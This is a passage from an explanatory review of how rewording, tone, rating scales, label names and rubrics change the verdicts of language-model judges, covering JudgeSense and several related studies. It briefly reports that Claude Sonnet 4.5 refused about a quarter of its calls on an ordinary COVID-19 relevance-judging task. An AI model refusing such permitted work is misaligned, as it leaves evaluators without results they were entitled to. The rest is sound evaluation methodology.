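| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct (yes or no) | 250 | TruthfulQA |
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together (1 to 5) | 250 | SummEval |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | TREC-COVID |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot responses is better | 130 | MT-Bench |

Each task has five instructions, and each item appears under two of them. One pair for coherence begins:

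> Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent).

> Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent).

Both instructions then ask for the number alone, and the summary to be rated is identical in both.

The 25 judges come from eight developers and include Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but no OpenAI model. They ran at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, and with written reasoning switched off where possible. The results may therefore not apply to judges that always reason before they answer.

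Each judge sees an item four times, twice under each wording. The basic measure, the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of matching verdicts:

$$JSS = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,p')\in P}\delta\big(j(p),j(p')\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of paired prompts, $j(p)$ is the judge's verdict on prompt $p$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ. When the two prompts use different wordings, the score is the agreement across wordings ($JSS_{para}$). When they are identical, it is the repeat agreement ($JSS_{rep}$). The study's main result, or endpoint, is the difference:

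$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{para} - JSS_{rep}$$

A negative value means that rewording lowers agreement. The human labels play no part in the calculation.

A judge that answers "yes" to everything would look perfectly stable when the question is reworded, so Bellibatlu and colleagues checked how evenly each judge spread its verdicts. By their entropy measure, even the most lopsided judge gave its most common answer only about 70% of the time on a two-answer task, so none of the judges looked stable merely because it always gave the same answer.

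### How much agreement rewording costs

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by far the most on coherence. The table shows the average losses as positive numbers and leaves out judges whose repeat agreement on a task was below 0.90.

| Task | Judges included | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02 when judges are grouped by developer? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
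| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

A new wording changed about 18 more coherence ratings per hundred than repeating the same wording did, and three or four more relevance choices per hundred.

The 0.02 in the last column is the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues decided to treat as important. They had a good reason not to test against zero. Suppose a judge gives verdict $v$ with probability $p_v$ under the first wording and $q_v$ under the second. Two independent calls with the first wording agree with probability $\sum_v p_v^2$, two with the second agree with probability $\sum_v q_v^2$, and one of each agree with probability $\sum_v p_v q_v$. If repeat agreement is the average over the two wordings, the expected endpoint for the item is

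$$\sum_v p_v q_v - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_v p_v^2 + \sum_v q_v^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v (p_v - q_v)^2$$

This is below zero whenever the two wordings lead to different probabilities, however slightly. Two wordings are unlikely to give exactly the same probabilities, so with enough data a test against zero would find an effect for almost any judge.

Grouping by developer matters because models from the same company often share training data and tuning methods. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and if they share a weakness, treating them as independent counts the same evidence seven times. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated all the judges as independent, the losses on all four tasks were clearly above 0.02. When they grouped the judges by developer, only the losses on coherence and factuality were. If the threshold had been 0.05, only coherence would have passed, even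 with the judges treated as independent.

They also checked whether the results depended on the particular items. Many items share a source document or question, so they resampled the sources instead of individual items. The range for the relevance loss was 0.030 to 0.046, entirely above the threshold, and the ranges for the other tasks were higher. This is consistent with the grouped test, because the relevance loss is fairly certain for these particular judges, but eight developers are too few to show that judges in general lose more than 0.02.

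Judges also varied widely around these averages. On coherence, the most and least sensitive judges differed by 0.270. On relevance, 9 of the 24 judges lost less than 0.02. Within a model family, parameter count did not predict stability, so evaluators cannot assume that a larger model will be less sensitive to wording. Testing one judge on one task may also be inconclusive. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task in the table, the test had too little data to detect an effect as large as the one it estimated.

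### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat agreement removes random variation between calls from the estimate, but it can also hide a real wording effect. If a judge often disagrees with itself on the same prompt, agreement is already low, and rewording the prompt can't lower it much further.

For example, suppose two judges answer yes or no, and a rewording reverses each judge's usual answer on one item in ten. The first judge always gives its usual answer, so its repeat agreement is 100%, its agreement across wordings is 90%, and its loss is 0.10. The second gives its usual answer on only 70% of calls, so two identical calls agree 58% of the time, and two calls with different wordings agree 56.4% of the time. Its loss is only 0.016, which is below the threshold, even though the rewording reverses its usual answer just as often.

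In this simple model, a judge with repeat agreement $R$ shows only a fraction $2R-1$ of the loss that a noiseless judge would show. That fraction is 80% at a repeat agreement of 0.90 and 50% at 0.75. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore publish the results for judges below 0.90 but draw no conclusions from them. The cutoff limits the problem, but a judge just above it may still appear somewhat more stable than it is.

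They saw the effect when they ran a judge through an agent harness. Its repeat agreement fell by more than its agreement across wordings, so the difference between the two, which estimates the wording effect, was smaller than with direct calls. Someone who saw only the difference might have concluded that the harness made the judge less sensitive to wording. Publishing repeat agreement next to the difference prevents this mistake.

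### How much of the coherence loss comes from the scale

Coherence is the only one of the four tasks with more than two possible verdicts. Its five-point scale has four boundaries between neighbouring ratings, and a small shift in the judge's probabilities can push a rating over any of them. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point.

To estimate how much the finer rating scale contributed, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Averaged over judges, this removed 58.6% of the coherence loss, reducing it from 0.181 to about 0.075. That is roughly 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Coherence still has the largest loss of any task, but most of the difference from other tasks comes from the finer scale.

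A two-answer scale may hide a judge's instability rather than reduce it. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict at temperature 0 is still "yes", even though the two answers are now almost equally likely. The small loss on relevance could mean that judges compare passages in much the same way under both wordings, or that the two-answer format conceals a change. Bellibatlu and colleagues' design cannot separate these explanations. Evaluators could often do so by comparing the token probabilities under both wordings, if the provider returns them.

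### Is the sensitivity an artefact of rigid scoring?

Researchers also disagree about how sensitive language models are to wording in general. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) calls the sensitivity well documented. Its evidence includes an accuracy gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These figures describe models that answer test questions, and they depend on how researchers scored the answers.

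Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring caused much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. A model may give the right answer under every prompt but phrase it differently, and a simple scoring rule can mark some of those answers wrong. On the reading test NarrativeQA, for instance, the usual rule counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". For multiple-choice questions, a common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what it would write.

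Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers with the usual rules where these were available, and also with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it assess whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but twelve values with such a small standard deviation can span at most about 2.5 points, so the range was probably 1.7.) The ranking of four open-weight models also became much more consistent, with the average rank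 correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means the rankings are identical).

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule that used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions worked as well as the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for either method. This supports Hua and colleagues' explanation, because sensitivity was low whenever the scoring could recognise the same answer in different forms. Greater robustness in newer models cannot fully explain the low sensitivity, because for the older Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation across paraphrased prompts also fell, from 14 points under the usual scoring to 2 with a judge.

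Some sensitivity still remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation for the same four open-weight models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and adding stronger models to a group of weaker ones makes it easier to get a consistent ranking.

The paper's human check is also consistent with a real effect. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, 48% of questions had mixed results. A single deviation among the twelve templates is enough to make a question mixed, so switching from one template to another has a smaller effect. The students' marks had a kappa of 0.81 across templates, which implies that two templates led to different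 marks on at most about 9% of questions. Some of these differences may be marking errors, and the templates also changed the option labels and answer formats. But rigid answer matching cannot explain the remaining differences, because people marked the answers.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, also treat sensitivity as a property of the models. They tested 50 open-weight models and measured how small changes in a prompt change how combinations of input words contribute to the model's output score. Larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive. The measure can detect score changes that do not alter the final answer, so it does not show how often a user would notice a difference.

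### Why the judge's own sensitivity still needs measuring

Hua and colleagues' results are good evidence for using judges to compare free-form answers with a reference, but they provide much less evidence about whether rewording the judging instruction would change the verdicts. The twelve templates changed the question given to the tested model, while the judging instruction stayed essentially the same within each benchmark. In one further test, Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, without rewording the judging instruction, and got similar results.

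Bellibatlu and colleagues address this point in their reply. Evaluators who use a judge to remove the effect of wording on the tested model's score also need to know how much the judge's own verdicts depend on wording. The two studies are compatible because they vary different instructions.

The judges also had different tasks. Deciding whether "Option C" matches a reference answer of "C" leaves little room for interpretation, and Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with the students' marks on most of the benchmarks. Coherence ratings have no reference answer, and several ratings of the same text may be defensible. Changing the wording of the instructions could easily affect a judge's coherence ratings without affecting its decisions about matching answers.

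JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so its score can fall if one wording makes a judge more likely to add a sentence around its answer, even when the verdict has not changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore go too far when they add that the problem Hua and colleagues describe cannot inflate the JudgeSense estimate. They point to its strict parsing and small set of permitted answers, but strict parsing is part of what Hua and colleagues criticise.

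This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, where 33% of the answers it attempted were unreadable under one wording of each pair and 12% under the other. The items are about COVID-19, and Sonnet also refused to answer in about a quarter of its calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat Sonnet's measured loss of 0.158 as evidence of sensitivity to wording. They left Sonnet out of the relevance average because its repeat agreement was only 0.789.

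Unreadable answers probably explain little of the main result, because only five of the 25 judges gave any on coherence, the task with by far the largest loss. An evaluator testing a new judge can check this by comparing the share of unreadable answers under each wording before comparing the verdicts.

### What went wrong in the first version of JudgeSense

The authors withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious errors. That version contained 75 items written directly into the program, although the paper said they came from established benchmarks. In the pairwise tasks, the correct candidate always came first.

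Another error made judges look much more sensitive to wording than they were. Four of the five factuality instructions were questions about whether a response was correct, while the fifth was about whether it contained errors. For an accurate response, the right answer was therefore "yes" to four of them and "no" to the fifth, but the benchmark counted this difference as a disagreement.

Five instructions make ten possible pairs, and four of those pairs include the reversed instruction. If all pairs are equally common, a judge that answers every question correctly appears to change its verdict on 40% of items. The first version found almost the same rate of changed verdicts for every judge. This suggests a fault in the test, because different models would be unlikely to react equally to a real difference in wording.

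An earlier version also concluded, from only three judges, all from one developer, that the choice of judge mattered less than the response format. With 25 judges, the authors found instead that the choice of judge can matter at least as much as the format for coherence.

The rebuilt benchmark had new faults at first. The program assigned pairs of instructions to items in a fixed rotation that happened to match the alternation of true and false statements. Some wordings therefore appeared mostly with true statements and others mostly with false ones, so a difference between the items could look like an effect of the wording. The authors found such faults by checking how well a rule that ignores meaning could score. In the current version, choosing the longer candidate scores only 48% on relevance and 51% on preference, about the same as guessing.

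Figures from the withdrawn version are not comparable with the current losses, which come from new items and a different calculation. The withdrawn version covered thirteen judges and reported agreement on coherence between 0.39 and 0.99, without subtracting call noise.

### How to tell whether two instructions mean the same

The reversed question shows how much a study of wording depends on using equivalent instructions. If the instructions differ in meaning, a judge that follows both perfectly will look unstable.

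An automatic check requires the two instructions in each JudgeSense pair to allow the same answers, give no answer opposite meanings, use the vocabulary of their task, and not be near-copies of each other. All twenty instructions pass. The check would catch the old reversed question, but it cannot establish whether "better" and "stronger" set the same standard. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore call the equivalence of paired instructions an assumption.

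People can check this assumption without reading all 880 items. Each item's text is the same under both wordings, so any difference in meaning has to come from the instructions, and there are only ten pairs of instructions per task, or forty in total. The five coherence instructions are very close in meaning, since they all ask for a coherence rating and define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. The preference instructions differ more, asking which response is "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger". A grader could reasonably find a short, direct answer better for the user but a longer one higher in quality.

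Part of the preference loss of 0.045 could therefore reflect a real difference in meaning. The coherence loss is much harder to explain this way, because that task has the largest loss and some of the most similar instructions. To test the explanation for preference, one could compare the loss between "better" and "stronger" with the loss between two instructions that both use "better". JudgeSense does not allow this comparison on the same items, because each item appears with only one pair of instructions.

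Human approval does not guarantee that instructions are equivalent either. For the withdrawn version, two annotators marked all 500 published pairs as equivalent, yet only one of its five coherence instructions specified that 5 was the best rating. The other four gave a scale from 1 to 5 without specifying which end was good. Most readers would guess correctly, but a judge that read the scale in reverse would have given very different ratings. The current instructions remove this ambiguity.

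Two wordings that mean the same to a human reader are not interchangeable in practice if one leads to more refusals, more unreadable answers or lower repeat agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeat agreement on relevance, for example, was 0.685 under one wording and 0.893 under the other. Two of the relevance instructions call for A or B without specifying that the answer should contain nothing else, which may be why the judge added other text.

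Researchers need evidence from outside the judge to decide which instructions are equivalent. If they kept only the pairs that produced matching verdicts, they would find no wording effect for any judge. They could, for example, give the two wordings to separate groups of human graders and compare their ratings of the same items. If the groups differ no more than two groups with identical instructions would, the wordings are equivalent for people, and a larger difference in a language-model judge's verdicts is a fault in the judge. JudgeSense does not include such a comparison.

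## Changing the tone, the scale, the labels or the rubric

JudgeSense kept the question, the permitted answers and the scale fixed and changed only the phrasing. Evaluators often make other changes, such as adding a polite opening, replacing a five-point scale with a ten-point one, renaming a label or writing a longer rubric. These edits can change the standard the judge applies, and sometimes the task itself, though evaluators may regard them as details.

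### Severity shifts and scatter

An edit can change verdicts in two ways. In a *severity shift*, the judge applies a higher or lower standard, so most items move in the same direction. In *scatter*, some items move up and others move down. Suppose a judge rates ten answers from 1 to 10, and an answer passes if it gets at least 6:

| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Passes |
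|---|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Original | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 7 |
| After a severity shift | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 5 |
| After scatter | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 | 7 |

The severity shift lowers every score by a point, so answers 6 and 7 now fail. The answers stay in the same order, and lowering the pass mark to 5 restores all ten original verdicts. Scatter leaves the mean and the number of passes unchanged, but answers 5 and 7 now fail while 8 and 9 pass, so no pass mark can restore the original verdicts.

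With pass-or-fail verdicts, the two are easy to separate. If $b$ items go from pass to fail and $c$ go from fail to pass, then

$$b + c = |b - c| + 2\min(b, c)$$

Only the first term on the right changes the pass rate, because the second cancels out. In the table, the severity shift gives 2 + 0 and the scatter gives 0 + 4. Most real edits combine a severity shift with some scatter. The second term also includes call noise, which goes in both directions.

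### Tone

In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested five levels of politeness with three wordings of each. Eight judges scored how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, on up to 3,498 pairs that human assessors had already scored. Only the text around the rubric and output format changed. One of the rudest wordings was "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." One of the most deferential began "I would be incredibly grateful if you could kindly evaluate".

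Tone had a large and regular effect on only one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Under the neutral wordings, its average score was 0.54 points above the human average. Both the rudest and the most deferential wordings made it stricter and raised its weighted kappa with the human scores from 0.43 to about 0.48. For six of the other seven judges, neither extreme changed kappa by more than 0.023.

DeepSeek did not necessarily get better at recognizing relevant passages. It had been too lenient by the assessors' standard, and becoming stricter brought it closer to them. Zhang and Li express this idea as

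$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$$

where $\Delta$ is the judge's average under the neutral wordings minus the human average, and $D$ is how far a tone moves the judge's average. If a judge is 0.5 points too lenient and a rude wording lowers its scores by 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and $A$ is −0.2. If the judge is 0.5 points too strict, the same wording widens the gap to 0.7 and $A$ is +0.2. Agreement with humans should therefore rise when $A$ is negative and fall when it is positive.

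Across seven judges and four non-neutral tones, the rank correlation between $A$ and the change in kappa was −0.80. Both quantities come from the same scores, so chance variation could have produced part of the correlation. When the researchers computed $A$ on one half of the queries and kappa on the other, the correlation was still −0.68.

This is good evidence that tone acts partly through severity, but it covers only half of the prediction because no judge in the study was too strict to begin with. All seven were more lenient than the human assessors, so a slightly stricter tone always brought them closer. The rude wordings also discouraged explanations, so they differed from the others in more than tone.

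Tone probably also affected some passages' scores more than others. A uniform shift in severity would not change the order of the passages, apart from ties, but the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the order under the neutral tone and the orders under other tones ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. Some of this reordering may be due to noise between calls.

The study used three wordings for each level of politeness. Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa fell by 0.047 under the most deferential tone, but one wording caused the drop. That wording lowered kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, although a politeness classifier gave it the same score as the other two. If the study had used only that wording, it would have wrongly concluded that politeness had a large effect.

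### The rating scale

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. They combined four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) with three levels of detail in the instruction. They then converted every score to the 1 to 7 scale and compared it with the average rating of 10 or 15 people. A judge's *bias* is the average difference between its scores and the human ones.

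In 180 comparisons on toxicity, changing the scale alone moved a judge's bias by 0.19 points on average and by 0.93 at most. Most of the effect came from the −3 to 3 scale. Without it, the average change was 0.07 and the largest was 0.29.

The likely reason is that a judge may take 0 to mean "not toxic", although a harmless sentence should get −3 on this toxicity scale. The conversion turns that 0 into a 4, three points too high. On sentiment, where 0 does mean neutral, the average size of the bias was 0.08 points on both the −3 to 3 scale and the 1 to 7 scale. Describing each point of the scale also helped. With the longest instructions, including the −3 to 3 scale raised the average size of the toxicity bias only from 0.11 to 0.12.

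A judge's average score can change without the judge becoming uniformly harsher or more lenient. If a judge gave 0 instead of −3 to one sentence in ten and rated the rest correctly, its average would be 0.3 points too high, about the same as the bias that the −3 to 3 scale produced on toxicity (0.31). Subtracting 0.3 from every score would correct the average, but it would make the nine correct scores wrong and leave the tenth 2.7 points too high.

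The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had a smaller average error per sentence than the two coarser ones, 0.44 points against 0.55. This is partly because the human ratings are averages such as 4.3, which a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot match. But a finer scale also has more boundaries between ratings, so a rewording can change a rating more easily, as the coherence ratings in JudgeSense showed.

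### Numerical ranges

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the lowest and highest permitted scores in the instruction. In their main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote answers to six benchmarks and then judged the same answers under thirteen score ranges. Some ranges were common, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers converted each score to a percentage of its range.

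Results differed even among the common ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average score was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with either 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48.

On IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, replacing a 0-to-5 scale with one from −2.35 to 7.85 changed the average score by only 0.1 points, from 83.2 to 83.3. Yet 15.3% of the individual scores moved by more than 20 points, which is too much for rounding to explain. Some of these changes may come from variation between identical calls, which the comparison does not subtract.

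The most extreme results came from two ranges in which the judge's most common score was below the maximum, 6.2 to 7.2 and 3.7 to 4.7. When Kim and colleagues used a range of 6.0 to 7.0, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 7.0 in 78% of cases. With 6.2 to 7.2, it still gave 7.0 most often, in 59% of cases, but 7.0 is only 80% of the way up that range. As a result, 82% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with 16% for the range of 6.0 to 7.0. With 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, and 59% of scores differed by more than 10 points. Odd limits did not always cause this problem. With 1.3 to 2.04, the judge most often gave the maximum, and even a score of 2.0 is about 95% of the way up the range.

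On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the judge seems to have kept using 7 as its top score, so the obvious remedy is to state what earns the maximum. When the judge was told to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the 0 to 5 results fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. A mathematics answer can be plainly correct, but whether a response to an open-ended request is "perfect" is a matter of judgment. Listing the permitted scores without explaining them helped less on both benchmarks.

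Judges also varied greatly in their sensitivity to the range. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 ranges on science and mathematics questions, 5% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 13% from GPT-5.4 and 99% from Llama-3.1-8B. Few evaluators would choose a range like 0.74 to 1.48, so this comparison is a stress test. The differences between 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 matter more in practice.

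### More detailed rubrics

In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the same ten models whether answers to 600 very difficult questions were correct. The judges saw each question with the correct answer and returned "true" or "false". The instructions ranged from the basic task alone to a version that added rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

Their accuracy hardly changed, but their "leniency" fell by 28.9 percentage points. This sounds like an enormous severity shift. However, the paper defines leniency as the share of a judge's *errors* that are wrong passes, and there were few errors. The numbers of errors, worked out from the paper's percentages, show the change more clearly:

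| | Shortest instruction | Longest instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdicts | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong passes | about 330 | about 249 |
| Wrong fails | about 76 | about 226 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 52.4% |

The longer instruction removed about 81 wrong passes and added about 150 wrong fails, so the pass rate fell by about 1.9 percentage points. The paper's counts of changed verdicts show the same drop, with 2.5% of verdicts going from pass to fail and 0.6% from fail to pass. The judge did become more severe, but by much less than one might infer from the 28.9-point figure.

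Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low changed 2.0% of the verdicts, but wrong passes stayed at about 431 in 18,000 and wrong fails rose only from about 192 to 213. Nearly all of that change was scatter, and much of it may have been call noise. The longer rubric produced no more scatter than this, but unlike lower reasoning effort, it made the judges stricter.

One reason is that the longest instruction required judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response with a critical error even if its final answer looked plausible. A response that reached the right answer through bad reasoning could therefore pass under the shortest instruction and fail under the longest, even if the judge followed both correctly.

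For 553 of the 600 items, the study counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge configurations gave it. People decided the other 47. Two thirds of the configurations used one of the shorter instructions, so some of the 150 additional "wrong" fails may be cases where a judge correctly applied the stricter rule and most other configurations did not.

Models also responded differently to the same rubric. With the longest instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts from pass to fail and 1.0% from fail to pass. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 1.3% and 1.1%, so the changes nearly cancelled out. An evaluator cannot assume that adding detail will make a particular judge stricter.

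### The names of the labels

A judge that sorts items into categories usually gets a name and a definition for each category. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested whether the names matter when the definitions stay the same. The judge, GPT-4.1, read research questions generated from older astronomy papers, along with abstracts published later. It labeled each question as answered, partially addressed, posed but open (other scientists had asked it but not resolved it) or not addressed.

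Mao ran the judge on 90 questions at temperature 0 and compared its labels with those from four further runs:

| What changed | Cohen's kappa with the original run |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (first repeat) | 0.95 |
| Nothing (second repeat) | 0.91 |
| An equivalent rewrite of the instruction | 0.68 |
| Codes L1 to L4 instead of label names, same definitions | 0.57 |

The identical repeats in the study show that call noise cannot explain most of the disagreement. If chance agreement was similar in all the runs, the rewrite changed the label on roughly 20 of the 90 questions, and the codes changed it on just under 30. It is less certain that the codes were more disruptive than the rewrite, because there were so few questions. Agreement was also lower with the codes on a second set of labels, which recorded whether later research supported each question's premise, with kappas of 0.72 for the rewrite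 and 0.55 for the codes.

The judge also never used the code for "posed but open". Losing a whole category is different from a uniform shift in severity or random scatter. The judge had apparently relied on the name to recognize the category, even though the definition was still there.

The results do not show which version of the instruction was better, because there was no reliable human standard to compare them with. Two people who labeled the same questions agreed at a kappa of only 0.17. The categories were hard to apply, and a judge may depend less on label names when the distinction is clearer, as with "correct" and "incorrect". Mao recommends keeping the label names fixed, along with the rest of the protocol.

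### Answer format and default scores

*AgentJudgeBench* includes an experiment on "prompt format". Its judges rate an AI agent's plan for calling software tools on four criteria, including whether the plan uses the right tools and calls them in the right order. A fixed program scores the same plans, and the benchmark measures how closely each judge matches the program.

The structured instruction defines each criterion and explains what earns 0, 0.5 or 1. The free-form instruction leaves out these explanations and allows any number from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-32B judging plans by Llama-3.3-70B, the structured version improved agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the tasks. For QwQ-32B judging plans by SmolLM3-3B, the gain was only 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, and on hard tasks the free-form instruction did better by 0.8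 points. The two pairs differed in both the judge and the model that wrote the plans, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The experiment is better evidence about rubrics than about the choice between JSON and ordinary text, because both instructions require JSON with the same fields, while the rubric and the permitted scores differ. The structured instruction also tells the judge to treat the program's scores as the truth and to ignore parameter values, which the program also ignores. Some of the gain probably comes from telling the judge how the reference works.

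A smaller edit in the same benchmark changes severity more directly. The structured instruction tells judges to give a 1 unless they find a clear violation. In a separate test, judges that did not see the correct plan were told to default to 0.5 instead. On hard tasks, this raised the average agreement of six judges by 5.6 points for plans by SmolLM3-3B, but by only 0.4 points for plans by Llama-3.3-70B. SmolLM3-3B's hard plans contained far more errors (the program scored them 65.5% on average, compared with 84.5% for Llama's), so the default of 1 gave them more undeserved credit.

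As in the tone study, a stricter judge agrees better with the reference only if it was too lenient before. This may also explain why the structured instruction lost its advantage on SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, since the free-form version has no generous default. That is only a guess, because the judges in the format experiment, unlike those in the test of defaults, could see the correct plan.

### Instructions written by different people

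When several people write instructions for the same judging task, all of these features can vary at once. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write instructions for judging search results. All 30 received the same guidelines and wrote one instruction for each of three tasks: binary (is the passage relevant or not), graded (relevance from 0 to 3) and pairwise.

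After removing unusable submissions, the researchers had 72 instructions from 12 people and 12 models. They ran three judges at temperature 0 and compared the verdicts with human labels. The table shows the average agreement for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, and the standard deviation across instructions and two datasets.

| Task and measure | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---:|---:|
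| Binary (kappa) | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Graded (kappa) | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Pairwise (share correct in both orders) | 0.58 ± 0.37 | 0.85 ± 0.02 or less |

On the binary and pairwise tasks, GPT-4o's results depended heavily on who wrote the instruction. All the writers had published at an information retrieval conference and had experience with language models. But they had no chance to test their instructions on the judges and revise them, which most evaluators would do.

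A few complete failures may account for much of the spread. If a third of the human-written pairwise instructions had produced no correct verdicts and the rest had done as well as the model-written ones, the average would be 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.40, close to the actual figures. Some instructions also led judges to write a sentence instead of a single digit, so the researchers had to clean up the output. The wide spread therefore does not mean that GPT-4o's results would differ as much between two instructions that both work.

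Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that graded judging is the most sensitive to the instruction, but their variances mostly show the opposite. GPT-4o's results varied far less across human-written instructions on graded judging than on any other task. The two small judges, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, also varied less on graded judging in most comparisons, but their average kappas on that task were between 0.00 and 0.10, so most instructions performed about equally poorly.

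## Why a lower temperature can make wording matter more

Suppose a judge comparing answers A and B at temperature 1 chooses A 55% of the time under one wording of the instruction and 45% under another. Two calls disagree almost as often under the same wording as under different ones, so the wordings are nearly indistinguishable. Under the softmax formula, lowering the temperature raises the odds to a higher power, which moves the probabilities of choosing A under the two wordings further apart.

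| Temperature | Chance of A, first wording | Chance of A, second wording | Agreement of two calls, same wording | Agreement of two calls, different wordings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If both wordings favor the same answer, A, lowering the temperature eventually brings its two probabilities together. Chances of 60% and 90% at temperature 1 become 88% and nearly 100% at 0.2, and at temperature 0 the judge always chooses A. The gap may widen first. For example, chances of 55% and 60% at temperature 1 become 73% and 88% at 0.2, then both approach 100% as the temperature falls further.

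The effect of lowering the temperature therefore depends on how often two wordings favor different answers. Yagubyan found some evidence that this happens. Two judges compared ten pairs of answers 20 times under each of two instructions, and the majority verdict on several pairs differed between the instructions. The second instruction generally made verdicts less consistent, mainly on pairs that were already close. However, it also added step-by-step directions, and the majority of 20 calls on a close pair can change by chance. A firmer answer requires separating the effect of wording from random variation between calls.

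### Four sources of disagreement

Feng and colleagues run a judge on each item under $K$ instructions, with the candidates in both orders, and repeat each combination of instruction and order several times. They then map each verdict's label back to the candidate it refers to, which gives one of four results: candidate 1, candidate 2, a tie or an invalid output.

Let $P_{ko}$ be the list of probabilities of these four results under instruction $k$ and order $o$. $P_k$ is its average over the two orders, $P^o$ its average over the instructions, and $\bar p$ its average over everything. The notation $\|v\|^2$ means the sum of the squared entries of $v$. If two calls each use a randomly chosen instruction and order, the probability that they disagree is $U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \|\bar p\|^2$, which splits exactly into four components:

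$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{prompt}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{int}} + U_{\text{call}}$$

Each component in the table would equal 0.5, with the others at zero, for the judge in the last column.

| Component | Definition | Judge for which it equals 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert P_k - \bar p\rVert^2$ | Always chooses candidate 1 under half of the instructions and candidate 2 under the rest |
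| Order | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_o \lVert P^o - \bar p\rVert^2$ | Always chooses the candidate shown first |
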